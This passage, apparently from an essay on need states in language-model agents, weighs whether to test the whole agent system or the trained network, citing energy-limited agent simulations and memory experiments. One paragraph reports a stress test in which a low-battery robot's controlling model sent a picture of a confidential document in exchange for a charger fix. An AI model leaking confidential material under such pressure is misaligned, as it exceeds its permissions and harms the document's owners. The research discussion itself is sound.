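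In one of Masumori and Ikegami's simulations, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini stopped moving once they had plenty of energy, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. The GPT-4.1 mini agents resemble animals that have eaten their fill, but they had also reached the limit on reproduction, so they had less left to do. Draining their energy again while keeping that limit in place would show whether a shortage of energy affects their movement.

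In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) let a real robot's battery run low, made the charger appear broken to the language model controlling the robot, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though the researchers thought it might not have recognised the document as confidential. To learn whether the low battery played any part, they would have to make the same request when the robot was fully charged.

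### The whole system or the trained network?

A language-model agent that restarts with its gauge covered can pass the persistence test only by using its notes. Whether that counts depends on what the test is meant to assess.

On one view, the agent is the whole system, including the network, its notes, its software and its battery. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) takes this view, defining an agent's state as everything the agent retains from one step to the next, such as summaries, code and files, and treating the language model as the process that turns one state into another. If the state includes the notes, deleting them removes part of the agent.

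Memory can change what the same network does. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated delivery job with limited resources. In agents using GPT-5 mini, replacing a basic memory with a more structured one raised average hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 with one reasoning method and from 6.18 to 26.78 with another. With a third method, the benefit was weaker and less consistent. Testing GPT-5 mini by itself would have revealed little about how any of these agents would perform.

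This view requires knowing where the system ends, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents that need energy to survive leave written objects in a shared world that others can read and change. The paper argues that because the models' weights are fixed, lasting change has to come from the surroundings. If a public note about hunger counted as part of every agent that read it, one shortage would give the whole population a need state. A narrower boundary would include an agent's battery and private notes but exclude objects it shares with others.

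The opposing view is that the trained network is the right unit to test. Developers put the same network into many products, and they want to know what it will do in the next one. If a low-battery note changes an agent's choices only because a programmer wrote "URGENT" on it, they learn about the programmer's software rather than the network. The results on memory also partly support this view, since the benefit of a memory depended on the reasoning that used it.

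The whole system is a better unit than the network alone for deciding whether an agent has a need state. A network stored on a disk isn't short of charge and doesn't pursue anything. It may still be disposed to enter a need state when it is connected to a battery and receives a signal that the battery is low. A developer would want to measure this disposition before using the network elsewhere.

An experimenter can test whether a need state comes from the network or from the software around it by exchanging parts. Each of two networks would run with each of two memory systems, and all four agents would face the sorting bench with a low battery and with a full one. If only the two agents that share a network change their choices when the battery is low, that network has the disposition. If only the two that share a memory system do, the way the software presents the shortage is responsible.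 If only one of the four does, the need state depends on that particular combination. The result is hard to predict. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have so far gathered little evidence on how memory and tools affect the cognitive status of language models.
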